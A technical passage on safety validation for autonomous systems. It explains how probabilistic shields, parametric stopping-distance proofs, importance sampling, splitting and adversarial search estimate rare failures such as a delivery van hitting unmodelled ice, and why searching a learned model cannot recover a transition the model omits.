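A robust shield's guarantee depends on knowledge that the records don't contain. To draw the transition graph, the designers must think of each hazard, but they don't need to know how likely it is. That is much less than a full model requires, and it may be a fair assumption for a machine with a few well-understood faults. But if the designers omit the transition from the short route to the ice, the worst-case analysis omits it too, and the shield permits the route after any number of clean trips. A value of $p_{\min}$ that is too high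 has the same effect once the stopping rule applies.

A simulator can also omit rare transitions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw their samples from a simulator, so they can test every action in every state without harm. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the gridworld requires 22.5 million samples. If the van's simulator has no ice, 20,000 samples without a crash lower the upper limit on the crash probability to 0.02%, and the shield permits the short route. That limit is correct for the simulator, but it doesn't account for ice on the real route.

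Experts can also supply the structure as equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point. When the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield starts with cautious bounds on them and tightens the bounds as it measures the train's response. If the brakes command at most $B$, the train can count on a braking rate of $\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$, and from speed $v$ it needs a distance of

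$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi)}$$

where $\underline\theta$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. At 20 metres per second with $B=1$, bounds of 0.5 and 0.1 give a stopping distance of 500 metres. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, it falls to 227 metres, and the shield lets the train go faster for longer.

This means the train doesn't have to test every speed and position separately, because each measurement gives information about all of them. It also allows for weak brakes before any have failed. But the proof assumes that the equation is right and that the measurement noise has a known distribution. If wet leaves weaken the brakes on one stretch of track, $\theta$ isn't constant, and measurements from dry track make the shield too permissive there. In another example, Feng and colleagues let the slope of the track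 vary from place to place. The experts then have to supply the strongest possible effect of the slope and a limit on how quickly it can change.

None of these methods has an interval for ice if the van's software represents only dry and wet roads. Designers could add one extra unsafe state, "anything else", as a possible successor of every action. After 500 trips with only familiar outcomes, the upper limit on its probability would still be 0.74%, and the shield would block the route. The long route would then need 3,688 clean trips as well, because nobody can use a graph to rule out "anything else". The extra state also works only if the software detects that an outcome is new. If it records ice as a wet road, it never records "anything else", and the upper limit for that state shrinks with every trip.

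## Searching for rare hazards before deployment

A robust shield keeps the van off the short route, but it may need data from thousands of ordinary trips before it permits even a safe route. Testers learn little from most of those trips because nothing unusual happens. They can learn more from each trial by making unusual events more common. For example, in a simulator that includes ice, they could put ice on every tenth trip and then correct the results for the extra ice.

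P-CIRCA is a planner for systems that can't avoid all risk. It uses a model of the possible transitions to make a plan, then simulates the plan many times to check that its failure probability stays below a set limit, often 1%. If failures are rare enough, even a very long simulation contains none, so in 2013 Potts and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in the simulation and gives each occurrence less weight.

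### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Suppose a hazard occurs in a fraction $p$ of trials. If testers run $n$ ordinary trials and count the occurrences, the typical error of their estimate, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

With $p=10^{-4}$, they need about a million trials to get this error down to 10%. Suppose they change the simulator so that the hazard occurs in 10% of trials. This makes it 1,000 times as common, so they count each occurrence as 0.001. After 900 trials they expect 90 occurrences, which gives an estimate of $90\times 0.001/900=10^{-4}$. The relative error is again 10%, because the same formula applies with 0.1 in place of $p$.

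In practice, testers know the probabilities of small events and want to find out how often these combine into an accident, so they can calculate weights such as 0.001 without knowing the accident's probability in advance. Suppose a drone crashes if it meets four strong gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. If the testers raise the probability of a gust to 0.6, about 13% of trials end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of $(0.1/0.6)^4\approx 0.00077$. Knowing only the probability of a single gust, the testers can then estimate the probability of a crash with a 10% error from about 670 trials.

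The best odds would make every run end in failure. If $h(s)$ is the probability of failure from state $s$, testers should replace the probability $P(s,s')$ of each transition with

$$P(s,s')\,\frac{h(s')}{h(s)}$$

Every run then has a weight equal to $h$ at the starting state, which is the number they want. But this requires knowing $h$, so they have to approximate it.

Loops in the model cause a further difficulty. In an example by Potts and colleagues, a system stays in one state for up to 200 steps, with a 0.01% chance of failing at each. The best odds of failure rise from 0.5% at the first step to 100% at the last, but the model has only one transition to failure, which can have only one probability. They therefore replace the loop with separate copies of the state, although in a larger model the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of steps. (They also prove that a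 graph without loops always allows the best odds. The proof assumes that every path has an edge of its own, which is false if a road forks and rejoins twice, but the formula above gives the same result.)

Badly chosen odds can make the estimate worse than ordinary simulation would. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, describe two common problems. If the first simulations contain no failures, the algorithm has nothing to learn better odds from. If it concentrates too narrowly on the failures it has found, an occasional failure elsewhere gets an enormous weight, and the variance of the estimate can be infinite. For normally distributed disturbances, they prove that the variance is finite if every component of the test distribution keeps more than half the original variance in every direction. A finite variance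 may still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

### Restarting from states closer to failure

Splitting changes where the simulations start without changing the probabilities. Suppose a drone has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting into a building. The testers choose three distances from the building that divide the approach into four stages, the last ending at the wall, so that a drone that starts any stage has a 10% chance of completing it.

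They first simulate 3,600 flights, of which about 360 reach the first distance. They save the simulator's state when each of these flights reaches it, start 3,600 new simulations from the saved states with fresh gusts, and repeat this for the remaining stages. They then estimate the crash probability by multiplying the fractions of flights that complete each of the four stages. With 14,400 partial flights, the relative error is about 10% if the restarted flights behave like independent ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also describes an adaptive version, in which the algorithm sets the thresholds between stages by keeping a fixed share of the runs, those that came closest to failure.

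Splitting works badly for a hazard that arrives in a single jump. Just before the van hits the ice, its speed and position are the same as on any other trip, so testers have no state closer to a crash to restart from. Testers who already knew about the ice could use road temperature as the measure of closeness.

### Tests on systems that rarely fail

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) extends a method that approaches failure in stages. The extended method calculates how to change the test conditions to bring the system closer to failure, and uses a neural network to transform the space of conditions so that successive stages are easier to compare. On each task, every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs, and the researchers repeated each estimate ten times. The table gives the root-mean-square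 error relative to the true failure probability (for the racing tasks, only the random part of the error).

| Task | Failure probability | Ordinary simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.0016% | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Landing the first rocket | 0.0023% | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Landing the second rocket | 0.024% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing controller | about 0.0025% | 104% | 101% | 48% |
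| Second racing controller | about 0.00095% | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the hill task, other researchers had formally proved that the controller works from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and found failures. The two racing controllers had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the one with 903 failed more than twice as often.

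In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the odds of each disturbance depend on the system's current state. They tested this on a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft and an F-16 pulling out of a dive. The failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the average absolute error was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation would produce only about one pendulum failure in that many runs.

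On the pendulum, an older method that uses the same odds in every state sampled falls to only one side, and its estimate was about 54% too low.

### Letting an adversary look for failures

Testers who only want an example of a failure don't need weights. They can let an optimiser or a reinforcement learning agent control the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's movements, and reward it for causing a crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this search for any failure from searching for the most likely one and from estimating the failure probability. Delecki and colleagues point out that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, so repairing that failure and finding no other is weak evidence that the system is safe.

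An adversary could test a shield by starting in states that the shield classifies as safe and trying to cause an accident. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies importance sampling to the similar problem of finding failures that begin inside a set of supposedly safe states.

The search can also target prediction errors. In *PROWL* (2026), an agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour learns to find situations that a video world model predicts badly, and the model then trains on them. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for natural inputs that make predictions fail badly, and reports repeatable failures that conventional evaluations had missed.

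### Why searching the learned model cannot recover an omitted transition

To find a hazard, testers need the real system or a simulator that can produce it. The game that exposed the error in Beacon met this condition because the competent planner used the true rules.

Suppose the van's operators run the search inside their learned model, which gives the transition from the junction to the ice a probability of zero. If importance sampling leaves that probability at zero, no run contains ice. If it raises the probability to 0.1, the van crashes in the simulation, but each crash has a weight of $0/0.1=0$ and adds nothing to the estimate. Splitting never reaches the ice from the junction, however often it restarts. An adversary can't choose the ice either, because it can choose only among outcomes that are possible in the model.

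For an unbiased estimate, Delecki and colleagues set the usual condition that the test distribution must give a positive probability to every failure that is possible under the original distribution. If the original distribution comes from the learned model, which gives a crash on ice zero probability, the test can meet this condition without including that crash. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of conditions is known, and warn that a gap between simulation and reality could make testers overconfident.

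An underweighted transition is easier to find than a missing one. Suppose the model gives a crash a probability of one in a million, when the true value is 0.002. If the search raises the crash probability to 10%, 900 runs would produce about 90 crashes and an estimate of one in a million, with an error of only 10%. That estimate closely matches the model's probability but is 2,000 times lower than the true one. The search is still useful if engineers treat the crash as a reason to collect real evidence. They could also switch the permission decision to a yes/no rule, which ignores the probability.

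*StressDream* (2026) searches a learned video model for failures that are plausible under the model but rare in its predictions. In tests on a simulated car with known dynamics, it found possible failures that ordinary predictions missed. Without the plausibility requirement, such a search could produce a crash on any road, and the model would provide no way to distinguish a real hazard, such as ice, from an invented one.

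A search for hazards inside a learned model might find very little, as an experiment with a walking robot shows. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained neural simulators of a four-legged robot on recordings of 10,000 steps without a fall. Walking policies trained inside the single-network simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. The study covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware.

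Neural models can sometimes predict failures that weren't in their latest training data. According to *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. The model may have learned to predict these failures from data it was trained on before fine-tuning. The failures also resulted from visibly inaccurate movements, whereas the van crashes after driving exactly as it does on a safe trip.

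### Adding transitions that no record contains

Physical laws can supply some missing transitions. The train's stopping-distance formula also works for a van on a level road, where friction limits the braking rate to $\mu g$ ($\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is gravitational acceleration). At 10 metres per second, the van needs at least 6.4 metres to stop on a dry road with $\mu=0.8$ and 51 metres on ice with $\mu=0.1$. If the designers assume friction can fall that low, they can add a transition from braking 20 metres before an obstacle to hitting it, even if every recorded van stopped in time. But the formula can't show whether ice forms on the route, and it leaves out other causes of a collision, such as a software fault that delays the brakes.

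A physics simulator can turn such laws into training data. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that training robot world models on simulated failures reduced the error in predicted object positions by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects that weren't in the additional training data. But a model trained on failures can still be inaccurate. Singh trained a learned simulator on six million transitions from a physics model, including noisy and random movements. A policy that walked well in the physics model fell in 15.5% of episodes in the learned simulator. Singh traced part of the problem to mistakes in the training setup.

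In hazard analysis, engineers go through the system and its surroundings, ask how each part could fail, and work out what would follow. For the van, they might list ice, worn brakes and a dirty camera, and add a transition to the model for each. A yes/no shield needs only these transitions, but a probabilistic shield also needs a probability or a cautious range for each one.

The engineers can overlook a hazard, especially a combination of conditions, because thirty conditions can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A hazard can also be on their list but left out of the shield. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that hazard analysis, simulation and testing often rely on different models and assumptions. If the analysts list ice, for example, someone still has to add it to the states in the van's software.

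Accident records draw on far more experience than one operator has. A hazard that causes one crash in a million trips has about a 10% chance of causing a crash in a company's first 100,000 trips, but would cause about 50 crashes in 50 million trips across a country. The records often omit near misses, and they can't provide a probability without the number of safe trips. They also contain nothing about faults specific to a new machine, or about places where only that machine will go.

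Engineers can also cause failures deliberately in settings where a failure does little damage. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot demonstrations and spoiled them in controlled ways, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran each altered version to see whether it failed, then used the results as training data. Before this training, a world model predicted success for 80% of 484 actual failures in one set of simulated tasks. Four retrained models did so for between 30% and 43%.

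The model also learned more from the deliberate failures than from the same number of failures in a robot policy's ordinary attempts. The gap between its predicted values for successful and failed actions was 0.124 with the deliberate failures and 0.014 with the ordinary ones. On a real robot arm, the share of failures that the model wrongly predicted would succeed fell from 90% to 33%.

The improvement had limits. In one of the retrained models, false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, for which Xu and colleagues had created no deliberate failures, the model still distinguished success from failure no better than chance.

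If the amount of training data is fixed, adding unusual cases can also leave too few ordinary ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, using a simple classifier that had to learn one general rule and ten exceptions. When the training data included examples of all ten exceptions but less varied ordinary cases, the classifier's accuracy on nine of the exceptions rose from 45.4% to 77.2%, while accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92.4% to 70.8%.

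The van's operators could test braking and steering on a closed track with artificial ice. These trials would show how the van behaves on ice, but not how often it will meet ice on the short route. If the operators added 20 deliberate crashes to their 500 safe trips, the estimated crash risk would be 3.8%, about 19 times the true value. They need to record the surface for each trial and estimate the frequency of ice separately, perhaps from weather records. Those records may also miss some ice, because a shaded stretch of road can freeze while the nearest weather station reports temperatures above zero.
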